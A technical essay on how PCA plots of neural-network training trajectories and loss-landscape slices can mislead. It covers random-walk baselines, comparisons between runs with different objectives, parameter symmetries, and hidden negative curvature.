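The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so in a long walk component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

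$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach this formula indirectly. They divide by $n(n+1)/2$, the total squared distance before PCA subtracts the average, and then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Moore and Ahmed calculate that the total after subtraction is $(n^2-1)/6$, and dividing by this total gives the formula directly.

For a random walk in millions of dimensions, the first principal component explains 60.8% of the variance and the second explains 15.2%. Together they explain 76%, which both papers round to 80%. Twelve components explain 95%. A random walk therefore looks mostly two-dimensional, even though it has no structure.

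The shape of the plot follows from the eigenvectors. In a long walk, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Writing $x = \cos(\pi t/n)$ and using $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ gives

$$y = \cos(2\pi t/n) = 2x^2 - 1$$

This is a parabola. As $t$ runs from 0 to $n$, $x$ moves steadily from one end to the other, while $y$ reverses direction once, exactly halfway. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so this is the same pattern that Lorch saw in every successful run. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the simulated and predicted components generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result still holds if the steps are larger in some directions than in others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

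The smooth curve looks little like the walk itself, which turns by about 90 degrees at every step. A principal direction is a weighted sum of all the steps, and PCA sets the weights after the walk is finished so that the slow changes stand out. A walk of 1,000 steps of length 1 is 1,000 units long, but its projection onto the plane is only about 42 units long.

### What counts as a high percentage

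The 76% figure applies to long walks measured from their average position. Shorter walks score higher, as do walks measured from their first or last checkpoint without a further subtraction. The same kind of calculation gives these shares for the best two components:

| Checkpoints in the random walk | Measured from the average | Measured from the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.5% | 92.9% |
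| 10 | 77.8% | 90.7% |
| Very many | 76.0% | 90.1% |

If Li and colleagues measured from the final checkpoint alone, the 40% to 90% of variance they reported for their image classifier is therefore no higher than a random walk would give. If their PCA routine also subtracted the average, only the upper part of that range exceeds the random-walk baseline. Readers need to know the number of checkpoints and the reference point to judge whether an explained variance is high.

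Averaging checkpoints before PCA raises the baseline further. In a random walk, 68% of the variance of four consecutive checkpoints lies along one direction. Replacing each checkpoint with the average of itself and the four before it raises this to about 95%, because neighbouring averages share most of their steps. The 94% that Zhou and colleagues found after averaging language-model checkpoints should be compared with a random walk averaged in the same way.

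PCA behaves similarly on other smooth data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a study by Shinn showing that PCA extracts oscillating components from the smooth signals common in neuroscience, whether or not anything in the brain oscillates.

### Two random walks make a fork

Lorch left open whether plotting several runs on the same axes with a single PCA would be useful. The papers on random walks do not cover this case either, but a short derivation extends their result to it.

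Suppose two independent random walks, A and B, start at the same point and take $n$ steps each. Following A backwards from its end to the start and then continuing along B gives a single random walk of $2n$ steps, because a reversed random step is still a random step. PCA ignores the order of the checkpoints, so the joint plot of A and B is the plot of this longer walk, which is a parabola. The shared start is the halfway point of the longer walk, so it lies at the vertex of the parabola, and A and B each form one arm.

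In terms of $s$, the number of steps since the start, the two coordinates are proportional to

$$x = \pm \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{2n}\right), \qquad y = -\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{n}\right)$$

with a plus sign for one run and a minus sign for the other. The first component separates the runs and explains 60.8% of the variance, while the second measures how far both have moved from the start. If the runs had used different objectives, it would be tempting to call the horizontal axis "the difference between the objectives" and the vertical axis "shared progress". In this case both axes come from noise.

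The fork still appears if we measure from the starting model instead of the average. The two walks are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and each has its own main direction. These two directions tie for the largest share of the variance and together explain 81% of the total. The plot shows two straight lines that leave the start at a right angle.

Real runs satisfy these assumptions only in part. Two runs that use the same batches in the same order have correlated noise, which narrows the fork. For example, if each step of one walk has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the matching step of the other, the straight lines meet at 60 degrees instead of 90. Training also moves in consistent directions, which a random walk does not. But independent noise produces a clean fork by default, so the fork alone is not evidence that two objectives pull a network in different directions.

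### Momentum and a bowl-shaped loss

A plain random walk leaves out most of what an optimiser does. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein first add momentum, with a carry-over fraction $\gamma$. The eigenvectors are still cosines, and in very long walks the variance shares do not change. In shorter walks, the leading components have a larger share of the variance because momentum smooths out rapid changes. Their formula closely matched simulations of 1,000 steps except at $\gamma = 0.999$, where momentum carries over about 1,000 steps and the walk is too short to reach its long-run behaviour. Momentum makes the curves smoother, as Lorch observed, but it isn't needed to produce them.

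They then put the walk in a bowl, where each step includes a pull towards the minimum:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

A walk that starts at the bottom at first behaves as if the ground were flat. As it moves outwards the pull grows, until it balances the tendency of random steps to drift away. This happens at a distance of

$$r_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

after roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the distance is about seven step lengths and the walk reaches it after about 50 steps. It then wanders over a sphere of that radius and, in a high-dimensional space, practically never returns to the minimum.

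The shape of the plot depends on how much of the walk it covers. In simulations of 1,000 steps, a walk in a bowl with $\alpha = 0.0001$ traced almost the same curves as a walk on flat ground. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the walk had crossed the sphere many times, its variance was spread over many components, and the curves were unrecognisable.

Real loss landscapes are steeper in some directions than in others. A random walk soon stops spreading in the steep directions but keeps spreading in the flat ones. After 1,000 steps from the bottom with equal noise, a direction with $\alpha = 0.0001$ has about 170 times the average squared displacement of one with $\alpha = 0.1$. PCA therefore favours the flat directions, so a plane chosen by PCA can make a landscape look gentler than the one the optimiser moved through.

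### Real training runs against the baseline

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They saved the parameters at every step in three 1,500-step windows, at the beginning, middle and end of training. The ResNet checkpoints were too large for their PCA, so they first projected them onto a random 30,000-dimensional subspace.

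At the beginning of training, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle, its variances looked more like those of a random walk in a bowl, except for the first component. The ResNet's variances generally matched those of a random walk, again except for the first component, which was larger than the baseline and dominated most strongly at the end. In the middle of training, the ResNet's plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. The visible difference was a slight outward turn at the two ends of the parabola.

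A steady drift explains both differences. Suppose every step includes a movement in one fixed direction, a tenth as long as the random part. Random steps mostly cancel, so the net distance they cover grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the drift accounts for five-sixths of the variance, and the first component explains about 93% and the second 2.5%. The horizontal coordinate also becomes nearly proportional to time instead of following a cosine, which slows down near its ends, so the ends of the parabola stretch outwards.

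Chatzimichailidis and colleagues go further, arguing from the same theory and their LeNet spiral that PCA always gives the same trajectory and is therefore useless. They are largely right about the overall shape, since PCA shows a parabola or a spiral by default, but "always" is too strong. The ResNet's first component was measurably larger than the baseline, and its size changed during training. A plain random walk also doesn't predict the sharp bend that Li and colleagues saw when they lowered the learning rate.

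Even so, the excess in the first component adds little evidence beyond the falling loss, because any run that makes steady progress drifts. To compare two objectives, a researcher needs to know whether their runs drift in the same direction. Explained variance doesn't show this, since two runs with equal explained variance can drift in perpendicular directions.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) applies the baseline to small transformers that learn arithmetic with remainders. These networks "grok", meaning that they memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. For their attention weights, the first component explained 68% to 83% of the variance, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random walk. The lower figure is only about 7 points above 60.8%, but a gap of that size can still be significant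 because the first component's share varies less from walk to walk as the number of dimensions grows, as Moore and Ahmed found.

The drift that rules out a random walk could come partly from weight decay. In the main grokking runs, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. Unless gradients counteract it, this removes 63% of each initial weight within 1,000 steps, moving the weights steadily in a fixed direction regardless of what the network learns. Weight decay cannot fully explain the drift, however, because the first principal component also accounted for a fairly high share of the variance in runs without it.

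### Better baselines

The formula $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ assumes steps of similar size, which real training rarely has. A more careful baseline copies the run's step sizes. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a text, adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each path, they built a random walk with the same jump lengths, but shuffled their order and chose the directions at random. They then counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

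| Model | Actual path | Matched random walk |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8 | 51.3 |

A random walk would show most of the apparent simplicity seen with the three smaller models. The largest model's path spread over more dimensions than its random counterpart, although 83 components out of 4,096 would have seemed remarkably few without the comparison. These paths track an input vector, not a network's weights, but the method also applies directly to checkpoints.

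A commenter on *The Purposeful Drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the random-walk effect, proposes comparing PCA results with those from data resampled to destroy its correlations. Shuffling the parameter values independently between checkpoints would make the test too easy, because even a random walk has strong correlations between neighbouring positions. Tarasov and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling the steps and adding them up again.

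Moore and Ahmed suggest two further checks. One is to compute the principal directions from the first half of a path and measure the variance of the second half along them. For a random walk with equal movement in all directions, they found that the apparent dominance of the first component largely disappeared. With a lasting drift, the first component would remain dominant because the path keeps moving in the same direction.

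Their other check uses distances in the full space and needs no plane. In a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance between two checkpoints grows in proportion to the number of steps $s$ between them. A drift of length $\delta$ per step adds a term that grows faster:

$$D^2(s) \approx s + \delta^2 s^2$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ as before, the drift adds 10% to the squared distance over 10 steps, but over 1,000 steps it contributes ten times as much as the noise. The influenza data gave a roughly straight line. Moore and Ahmed took this as evidence of a high-dimensional random walk, although earlier work had fitted the same kind of data with five dimensions or fewer.

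### When a turning point means something

Even a random walk reverses direction along its second component halfway through, so a turn in a training plot does not show that anything changed at that moment. *The Purposeful Drunkard* describes a project that misread a similar pattern while using random sampling to explore the surroundings of a trained network. Every large-scale measurement indicated that the sampler was stable, but its path traced a regular shape in the top two components, and the researchers concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden direction. The cause became clear later, when plots of pure random walks showed the same effect. The walk still looked random in 5 dimensions but traced a smooth arc across the plot in 500.

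Commenters warned against the opposite mistake. One argued that if training passes through distinct stages, the first PCA component tends to become a "developmental clock", which measures progress through the stages instead of elapsed time. The second component then turns near the midpoint of development, even if this is far from the middle of the run. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised caution. Another recalled a talk in which the turn came at different times for different training set-ups and seemed to coincide with the start of overfitting.

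We can therefore learn something from when a turn occurs that we can't learn from its existence. But a turn may come early simply because step sizes usually shrink during training. In the extreme case, a run that stops moving after the first fifth of its checkpoints can only turn within that fifth. Different learning-rate schedules alone can make two runs turn at different times.

Independent evidence can help distinguish between these explanations. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA on the outputs of small transformers during training, and treats a trend in the plot as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs has a matching trend. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) has a stronger case. Its plots track how language models' losses on individual tokens change during training, and the paths pivot in the same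 period when the models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict what follows. The one exception is a single-layer model, which cannot form the attention mechanism that the paper links to this ability. Its path does not pivot, and its use of earlier text does not improve in the same way.

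## What overlap and separation on a shared plane imply

If two runs are separated when projected onto the same plane, the runs themselves are at least that far apart. Runs that overlap on the plane may still be far apart in the dimensions that the projection discards.

### Why projected distances are never too large

Take a checkpoint $\theta$ from one run and a checkpoint $\phi$ from another, and project both onto a plane with orthonormal directions $u$ and $v$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the plane's centre. If $d = \theta - \phi$, and $r_\theta$ and $r_\phi$ are the two residuals, Pythagoras's theorem gives

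$$|\theta - \phi|^2 = (d\cdot u)^2 + (d\cdot v)^2 + |r_\theta - r_\phi|^2$$

The first two terms add up to the squared distance on the plot. The last term cannot be negative, so the distance on the plot is at most the distance in parameter space. Two checkpoints 5 units apart on the plot are at least 5 units apart in parameter space, however little of the variance the plane explains.

If two checkpoints project to the same point, they have the same coordinates on the plane, but they can be any distance apart in the directions perpendicular to it. For a model with a billion parameters, each point on the plane is the projection of a 999,999,998-dimensional space of networks.

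The lengths of the residuals bound the distance between two checkpoints that overlap on the plane. By the triangle inequality, two checkpoints that land on the same spot with residuals of length 3 and 4 are between 1 and 7 units apart. If both residuals have length 0.1, the checkpoints are at most 0.2 apart, so the overlap is good evidence that they are close.

The inequality requires orthonormal directions. If a plot draws non-orthogonal directions as perpendicular axes, which can happen after filter normalisation, two checkpoints may look farther apart than they are. They still have different parameters, because a fixed projection maps each parameter vector to only one point.

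When ecologists use PCA to compare the species in different samples, the plot can also make samples look closer together than they are. PRIMER-e's *Dosing experiment, Solbergstrand mesocosm*, part of a statistics manual for ecologists, describes 16 sediment samples that received different doses of pollutants. The first two components explained only 37% of the variance. Some high-dose samples were much further apart than they looked on the plot, and one was closer to a medium-dose sample than to any other high-dose sample.

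### Two objectives with the same picture

A small example shows how completely an overlap can mislead. Take two objectives with three parameters:

$$A = \tfrac12\big(x^2 + 4y^2 + z^2\big), \qquad B = \tfrac12\big(x^2 + 4y^2 + (z-3)^2\big)$$

Both runs start at $(4, 2, 0)$ and follow gradient flow. Each coordinate moves independently towards its best value, so the positions at time $t$ are

$$\theta_A(t) = \big(4e^{-t},\ 2e^{-4t},\ 0\big), \qquad \theta_B(t) = \big(4e^{-t},\ 2e^{-4t},\ 3 - 3e^{-t}\big)$$

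Now project both runs onto the plane $z = 0$. PCA of A's run alone would choose this plane, because that run never leaves it. The two projected runs are in the same place at every moment, and both follow the curve $y = x^4/128$ to the origin. The contours match as well, because on this plane

$$B(x, y, 0) = A(x, y, 0) + 4.5$$

The two contour maps therefore have the same shape and differ only in their labels. A reader could easily conclude that the two objectives train the network in the same way, but the runs separate from the first moment:

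| Time | Position of both runs on the plot | True distance between the runs | B's loss on the plot | B's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.00, 2.00) | 0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 0.5 | (2.43, 0.27) | 1.18 | 7.59 | 4.75 |
| 1 | (1.47, 0.04) | 1.90 | 5.59 | 1.69 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.00) | 2.59 | 4.65 | 0.23 |
| End | (0, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

A's run ends at $(0, 0, 0)$ and B's at $(0, 0, 3)$. On the plot, B seems to get stuck at a loss of 4.5, although its actual loss reaches zero.

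From start to end, A's run moves by $(-4, -2, 0)$ and B's by $(-4, -2, 3)$. The squared lengths are 20 and 29, so the plane captures all of A's squared displacement but only 20/29, or 69%, of B's. The two displacements are 34 degrees apart (cosine $20/\sqrt{20 \times 29} = 0.83$). The gradients at the start, $(4, 8, 0)$ and $(4, 8, -3)$, are already 19 degrees apart.

Reporting the residuals would have revealed the problem. A's final residual is 0 and B's is 3, so the endpoints must be exactly 3 apart.

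Joint PCA would also reveal the difference here, but this depends on how far the runs move together. With evenly spaced checkpoints from both runs up to $t = 5$, $z$ varies more than $x$ or $y$, so the joint plane includes most of it. If both runs instead start at $(400, 200, 0)$, their endpoints don't change, but the shared movement dominates the PCA. The joint plane then explains 99.98% of the variance, yet the final checkpoints appear about 0.01 apart when their true distance is almost 3.

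The high percentage does not reveal this. PRIMER-e's *New diagnostics for PCA/PCO plots* notes that, in general, explained variance does not measure how well a plot preserves the distances between points. A gap of 3 units is tiny compared with a path of more than 400, but under B, the loss is still 4.5 for A's final network and zero for B's.

### Separate planes can look even more alike

Plotting each run on its own PCA plane makes the comparison worse. B's run also lies entirely in a plane, because $z = 3 - \tfrac34 x$ at every moment. If $s$ is the distance from B's endpoint along the direction $(4, 0, -3)/5$, the two plots are:

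| | A's run on its own plane | B's run on its own plane |
|---|---|---|
| Path | $(4e^{-t},\ 2e^{-4t})$ | $(5e^{-t},\ 2e^{-4t})$ |
| Loss | $\tfrac12(x^2 + 4y^2)$ | $\tfrac12(s^2 + 4y^2)$ |
| Explained variance | 100% | 100% |

The contours are identical, the residuals are zero, and B's loss is correct everywhere. The paths have the same form, except that B's starts 5 units from the vertical axis instead of 4. PCA might rotate the axes within each plane, but this wouldn't change the shapes. Neither plot shows that the two horizontal axes are 37 degrees apart in parameter space.

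The distance inequality doesn't apply to trajectories projected onto separate planes, so even separation between them in the plots doesn't show that they are apart in parameter space. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* gives each objective its own plane, which limits what we can conclude from its matching plots.

### When one run determines the plane

A joint plane avoids this problem but mainly fits the run that moves farthest. That run's checkpoints have an excessive influence on the axes, like the outlying points described in PRIMER-e's *Ordination of samples by principal components analysis (PCA)*.

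Suppose that, measured from a shared start, run C passes through $(60, 20, 0)$ and ends at $(100, 0, 0)$, while run D passes through $(0, 0, 3)$ and ends at $(0, 0, 6)$. The best joint plane is $z = 0$. It captures 99.7% of the combined squared distance but none of D's, so D appears as a single dot at the start. D did move less than C, but it would be wrong to conclude from the plot that D didn't move.

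A simple remedy is to divide each run's displacements by the distance that run covers from start to end, use the rescaled runs to choose the plane, and project the original checkpoints onto it. In this example, the new plane captures all of D's squared distance and 98% of C's. The plot still shows how much farther C moved, and the distance inequality still holds because only the choice of plane has changed.

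### Contours and speed

Drawing both runs over one objective's contours creates further errors. Over A's contours, B's run appears to end at a loss of zero, as if training on B had also solved A, but the true value of A at B's endpoint is 4.5.

The two sets of contours had the same shape only because the example was built that way. If we replace $4y^2$ in B with $4(y-1)^2$, B's run ends at $(0, 1)$ on the plot. On A's contours, the run seems to have stopped too early, partway up a slope, even though this point is the lowest point of the slice on B's contours.

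A plotted path also doesn't show time. Gradient flow on $2A$ follows the same path as on $A$, but twice as fast. At $t = 1$, the run on $A$ is at $(1.47, 0.04)$ and the run on $2A$ is at $(0.54, 0.00)$, which are 0.93 apart. The distance inequality correctly shows that these two checkpoints differ, even though they lie on the same path.

To show that two paths differ, a researcher has to compare a checkpoint of one run with the whole of the other run. If the other run's projection stays at least 5 units from the projected checkpoint, the run stays at least 5 units from that checkpoint in the full parameter space. The other run's checkpoints must be closely spaced, because the line between two plotted points may not follow the run's actual path.

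### Different parameters can give the same function

Even a real separation in parameter space doesn't show that two networks behave differently. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the parameter transformations that leave a network's output unchanged for every input, such as reordering hidden units and rescaling ReLU layers.

Networks that use the tanh activation also have a sign-flip symmetry. Because $\tanh(-q) = -\tanh(q)$, the network $a\tanh(bx)$ computes the same function with $(a, b) = (2, 1)$ as with $(-2, -1)$, although these two parameter vectors are 4.47 units apart. Each hidden unit can flip separately, so a layer of ten units has 1,024 sign combinations for each ordering of the units.

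Other symmetries are continuous. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, attention heads determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. Each head calculates this from the product of two weight matrices, $W^Q (W^K)^\top$. For any invertible matrix $g$, replacing $W^Q$ with $W^Q g^{-1}$ and $W^K$ with $W^K g^\top$ leaves the product unchanged. If $g$ has 64 rows and columns, this gives a 4,096-dimensional family of parameter vectors that all compute the same function, and two vectors in the family can be arbitrarily far apart.

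### How far apart runs of the same objective end

Even if two runs with different objectives separate on a joint plane and their final networks compute different functions, the cause could be chance, because two runs with the same objective can also end far apart.

Lipton (2016) tested this in *Stuck in a What?* with a convolutional network of 819,557 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Five copies started from identical parameters and saw the same training examples in different orders. They all had the same objective but ended far apart. The distance between every pair of endpoints was roughly the same, and so was each endpoint's distance from the origin.

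Lipton then trained one network for ten epochs, until its training error was around 1%, and made five copies of it. These copies were also trained on the data in different orders and ended far apart, again at roughly equal distances from each other.

Independent noise would also produce the equal distances that Lipton takes as a sign of strong symmetry in parameter space. If each run ends at a common point plus independent noise of length $\rho$, the noise vectors are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so every pair of endpoints is about $\rho\sqrt2$ apart. The PCA results are also close to those of a long random walk. For a single run of 200 epochs, two components explained 81.4% of the variance and ten explained 95.6%, compared with 76% and 94% for the random walk.

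All the models reached zero training error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving afterward. The distance between two endpoints therefore depends partly on how long training continues after the error reaches zero.

A flat plot cannot preserve the distances between five equidistant endpoints, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other. If PCA uses only these endpoints, every plane within the four-dimensional space they span explains exactly 50% of their variance. Some of these planes put two of the endpoints on the same spot. Slight differences between the distances would then determine which plane PCA chooses, and therefore which runs seem to agree.

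### A baseline for the difference between objectives

To measure the effect of an objective, a researcher needs several runs of each objective from the same starting weights, with different random seeds to vary chance elements such as the order of the data. If runs of one objective are as far from each other as they are from runs of the other, the distance between the two groups isn't evidence that the objectives have different effects.

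The distances can also give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the change of objective shifts the endpoint by a distance $\Delta$, and each run adds independent noise of length $\rho$, roughly perpendicular to the shift and to the noise of the other runs. Then

$$D_{\text{within}}^2 \approx 2\rho^2, \qquad D_{\text{between}}^2 \approx \Delta^2 + 2\rho^2$$

If runs with the same objective end 10 units apart and runs with different objectives end 11 units apart, $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{121 - 100} = 4.6$. Most of the 11 units would be there even if the objective were the same. Averaging the endpoints of $k$ runs for each objective reduces the noise term to $2\rho^2/k$, so plotting the averages makes a consistent shift easier to see.

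A baseline is still needed when both objectives use the same data order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data order and no other random differences. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send two copies of a network to different solutions, separated by a loss barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between the two networks). The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

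A small change to the objective slightly alters the first few training steps, so it can have the same effect as slightly changing a starting weight. Two runs may therefore end far apart even if their objectives push the network in almost the same direction throughout. For runs with a fixed data order, a better baseline is a second run of the same objective with a tiny change to its starting weights.

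Parameter symmetries probably don't explain these separations. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers. They note that a better matching method might have lowered them, though they think this is unlikely. The copies' hidden layers also produced different representations, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

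Fine-tuning a pretrained network is generally more stable than training from random weights, so its seed baseline may be smaller. The baseline still has to be measured in each case, because more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

### A bowl-shaped slice does not show that the loss is convex

Even if both objectives have smooth, bowl-shaped slices, their full losses may not be convex, because a slice doesn't show how the loss behaves in directions outside the plane. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every slice of a convex function is convex, so a slice with two separate valleys proves that the full loss is not convex.

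Curvature explains why a slice can hide so much. Let $\kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_n$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian at some point and $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ the matching perpendicular directions. Along a direction $w$ of length 1, the loss has curvature

$$w^\top H w = \sum_i \kappa_i\,(w \cdot e_i)^2$$

The weights $(w \cdot e_i)^2$ add up to 1, so the curvature along $w$ is a weighted average of the $n$ curvatures $\kappa_i$. For a random direction, each weight is $1/n$ on average, so the expected curvature is the plain average of all the $\kappa_i$, which a few negative curvatures barely affect.

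Li and colleagues therefore caution that a convex-looking random slice shows only that the positive curvatures dominate. They checked for hidden negative curvature by calculating the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian across their plots. In the convex-looking regions the negative curvatures were insignificant. For DenseNet, an image network, they stayed below 1% of the positive ones over a large area.

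In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler examine how often random slices hide a saddle point, a flat point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. They constructed saddles with known curvatures of +1 and −1 (and one of zero) and took 10,000 random slices through each:

| Positive curvatures | Negative curvatures | Slices that failed to show a saddle |
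|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | About 30% |
| 1,000 | 800 | About 99.5% |
| 800 | 200 | All |

In the second case, the loss falls in 44% of the curved directions, yet nearly every slice looks like a minimum. Böttcher and Wheeler use random directions that don't have length 1, so the expected curvature along a random direction is the sum of all the curvatures, 200, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}800} = 60$. A negative curvature would be more than three standard deviations below the mean.

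They found the same effect in two image classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained. For ResNet-56, the curvatures at the end of training ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9. A random slice showed a minimum, while a slice along the directions of most negative and most positive curvature showed a saddle. For DenseNet-121, the curvatures ranged from −109.1 to 1,937.5, so the most negative was 5.6% as large as the most positive. Moving along the direction of most negative curvature reduced the training loss more than tenfold, though the test loss there was relatively high.

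Böttcher and Wheeler also reject the statement by Li and colleagues that the principal curvatures of a random slice (its largest and smallest) are weighted averages of the principal curvatures of the full loss. The disagreement is narrow, because the formula above does give a weighted average for every direction in the plane. But the directions of the slice's largest and smallest curvature depend on the Hessian, so their weights do not follow the simple random distribution that Li and colleagues describe. Both groups agree that a slice can look convex when the full loss is not.

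Both arguments concern random directions, but most plots of training runs use PCA directions, which depend on the run. A convex PCA slice doesn't even show that the positive curvatures dominate. Consider a saddle with two positive curvatures and 98 negative ones. Under noiseless gradient flow, a run that starts exactly in the plane of the two positive directions stays in that plane and descends to the saddle. Its PCA slice is convex, although the loss curves downward in the other 98 directions. This case is extreme, because real noise would soon push the run out of the plane, but it shows why the argument for random slices doesn't apply to PCA slices.

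The physics-informed networks are a more realistic example. Both objectives looked convex on the PCA planes of their runs, although the Hessian had clearly negative eigenvalues early in training.

*Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* uses a random plane to check whether the features on a PCA plane depend on the choice of projection. In an unstable run of its pole-balancing task, both planes showed a skewed landscape with little descent. This check can confirm that an irregularity isn't limited to one plane. It is much less useful for confirming that the landscape is a smooth bowl, because a random plane will usually miss the same few directions of negative curvature that the PCA plane missed.

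## Published plots that compare objectives or optimisers

The physics-informed networks mentioned above were trained by Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) for *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, which compares two objectives unusually directly. They trained the same small network from the same starting parameters on two objectives with the same solution. They concluded that the two landscapes are often similar, and smooth and convex near the solution. Their plots only partly support this, and don't show whether the two runs followed the same path.

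### Two objectives with one solution

The simpler of their two problems is to find a function $u(x)$ between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ that satisfies

$$u'' + f = 0, \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0$$

We can think of $u$ as the temperature along a thin rod whose ends stay at zero, and of $f$ as the heat supplied at each point. The network takes $x$ as input, and its output times $\sin(\pi x)$ is the estimate of $u$, so the ends are zero whatever the parameters. The Deep Ritz objective $\Pi$ is an energy that the true solution minimises, while the squared-residual objective $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the estimate violates the equation:

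$$\Pi(\theta) = \int_0^1 \Big(\tfrac12 u'^2 - f u\Big)\,dx, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\int_0^1 (u'' + f)^2\,dx$$

(This residual is the error in the equation and has nothing to do with the residual of a projected checkpoint.)

To see why the two share a solution, let $u^*$ be the true solution and $w = u - u^*$ the error. Integrating by parts and using $w = 0$ at both ends gives

$$\Pi = \Pi^* + \tfrac12\int_0^1 w'^2\,dx, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\int_0^1 w''^2\,dx$$

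where $\Pi^*$ is the energy of the true solution. The energy is lowest when $w$ is constant and the squared residual when $w$ is a straight line. Since $w$ is zero at both ends, it must be zero everywhere in either case.

The same formulas show that the objectives weight errors differently. If we write the error as a sum of waves, $w = \sum_k c_k \sin(k\pi x)$, then

$$\Pi - \Pi^* = \tfrac14\sum_k (k\pi)^2 c_k^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac14\sum_k (k\pi)^4 c_k^2$$

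Suppose training could adjust the wave sizes directly, starting from $c_1 = c_2 = 1$. Gradient flow would follow the curve $c_2 = c_1^4$ on the energy and $c_2 = c_1^{16}$ on the squared residual. When the first wave had halved, the second would have shrunk to 1/16 of its starting size under the energy and 1/65,536 under the squared residual. The two runs would start and end at the same points but take different paths. In a real network each parameter affects many waves at once, so the paths are less simple, but the two gradients still need not be parallel.

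The weighting also affects how fast training converges. *An operator preconditioning perspective on training in physics-informed machine learning* (2023) links the convergence of a simplified gradient descent on the squared residual to the "Hermitian square" of the equation's differential operator, combined with a second operator that depends on the network. For this equation, the Hermitian square is a fourth derivative, which gives the fourth power of $k$. Across the first ten waves, the curvature varies by a factor of 10,000 for the squared residual but only 100 for the energy.

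*Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS* (2026) points out that Deep Ritz applies only where the solution minimises an energy, but needs only first derivatives of $u$. The paper adds a penalty to each objective to enforce the boundary values. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard built these values into the network instead, which made the comparison cleaner. A boundary penalty is zero at the true solution, so it would not move the minimum of the squared residual, but a penalty of finite strength would generally move the minimum of the energy.

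### Similar percentages on separate planes

For the rod problem, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used a network with 480 parameters and the Adam optimiser. Their second problem was to find how a rubber-like disc deforms when a force twists it, for which they used 775 parameters. They ran PCA on the checkpoints of each run:

| Problem and objective | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
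| Rod, energy | 78.7% | 16.4% | 95.1% |
| Rod, squared residual | 79.7% | 12.5% | 92.2% |
| Disc, energy | 91.8% | 4.7% | 96.5% |
| Disc, squared residual | 90.0% | 6.2% | 96.2% |

All four totals are well above the 76% for a long random walk, so the runs moved in fairly consistent directions, as successful runs usually do. The percentages are similar for the two objectives, but this does not show that runs with different objectives moved in the same directions.

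Each run had its own plane, centred on that run's average parameters, and separate planes can make different runs look alike. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard do not report the angle between the planes, the distance between the endpoints or a joint plane, but they note that the parameters that solve the two problems are not equal. For the rod, a first check would have needed only a single dot product of two 480-number vectors, to find the angle between the two leading directions. For the disc, they do not say whether the two plotted runs shared a start.

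They also describe the loss as convex in the plane of the first two components for both objectives and both problems, but one of the four slices isn't convex. In the caption to the disc's squared-residual plot, they point out a small barrier on the straight line between the projected start and the projected end, and a convex function can't rise and then fall along a straight line. They plotted the logarithm of the loss, but this didn't create the barrier, because taking a logarithm preserves the order of the values. Even a convex slice would show little about the full loss.

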